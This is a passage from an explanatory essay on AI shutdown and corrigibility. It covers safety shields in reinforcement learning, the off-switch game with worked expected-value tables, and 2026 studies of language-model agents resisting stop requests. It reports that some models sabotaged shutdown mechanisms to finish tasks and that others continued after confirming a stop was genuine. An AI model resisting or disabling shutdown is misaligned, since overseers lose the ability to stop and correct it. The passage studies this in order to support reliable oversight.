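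Penalizing an agent for being overridden isn't always necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained behind a suitable shield can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. This result applies to the agent and shield together. The agent's own policy may still propose dangerous actions, so removing the shield after training isn't safe.

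Even with a penalty, the robot may never learn why "left" was bad, because the shield or the operator prevented the fall that would have shown it. If an operator blocks the robot at the edge 20 times, always during the day shift, the penalties fit "avoid edges", but also "avoid this spot in daylight" and "avoid this spot when the operator is here". The robot could follow any of these rules without another penalty until the first night shift. The same problem affects RLIF, which penalises takeovers.

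Designers can add the missing information by letting the robot fall in a simulator, or by having the operator mark the edge itself as dangerous. They should also keep the block in place, because the Pong agents forgot what they had learned from penalties.

### The off-switch game

A different approach is to build an agent that treats being stopped as evidence about what the operator wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering an action worth U to the operator but doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. An operator who knows U and decides rationally will allow the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and

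E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, so its average can't be smaller than the average of either. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that moving a pallet is worth 10 points and a 20 per cent chance that it does 20 points of damage:

acting: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot gains 4 points by leaving the decision to the operator, so it has no reason to disable the switch. If it were certain the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

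Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

The next table compares this robot with a more confident one, which thinks the action has a 98 per cent chance of being good.

| Operator's error rate | 80% sure: waiting | 80% sure: acting | 98% sure: waiting | 98% sure: acting |
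|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 2% | 7.8 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

The less certain robot does better by waiting as long as the operator errs less than a third of the time, while the confident robot does better by waiting only if the operator errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. An agent that becomes more confident as it learns therefore has less and less reason to defer to an operator who makes mistakes. Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

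Whether waiting is better than acting also depends on the kind of error the operator makes. If an operator caught only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but never refused a good one, waiting would still be worth about 4.5 points to the less certain robot, slightly more than acting. If the operator also refused 7 per cent of good actions, waiting would be worth slightly less than acting.

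For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

p(U) is the probability that the operator allows an action worth U, and p′(U) is how steeply it rises with U. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. If the operator's screen doesn't show whether an action is harmful, p(U) is nearly flat and the first term is close to zero. A better display therefore strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, as well as helping the operator decide.

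Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is only partly rational, waiting is the robot's best choice only if the robot is uncertain, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their game also makes the operator's decision the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself. Waiting does no harm in the game, but a car that waits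 for an answer may hit something.

### Language-model agents told to stop

Tests show that most language-model agents usually stop when told to, but not reliably. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found large differences between thirteen models. Some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told not to interfere.

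*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a less alarming reading. Once the thirteen models had a clear instruction to allow the shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of them. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated resistance in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer. This suggests that confusion explains much of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials with a robot but did not eliminate it.

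In newer tests in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), seven models failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of stop requests, depending on the kind of task. No model complied every time. Some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, and their stated reason was to finish the work first. That resembles the Sarsa robot at the junction, which disables its button because a stop prevents the delivery. But the tests measured only the models' behaviour, so they can't show whether being overridden in training contributed to it.

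Most models complied with a request less often when they couldn't check who had sent it. Without that check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey fake ones hidden in the files they were reading. An operator therefore needs a stop command that the agent can verify, and a way to end the program from outside if the agent doesn't obey.
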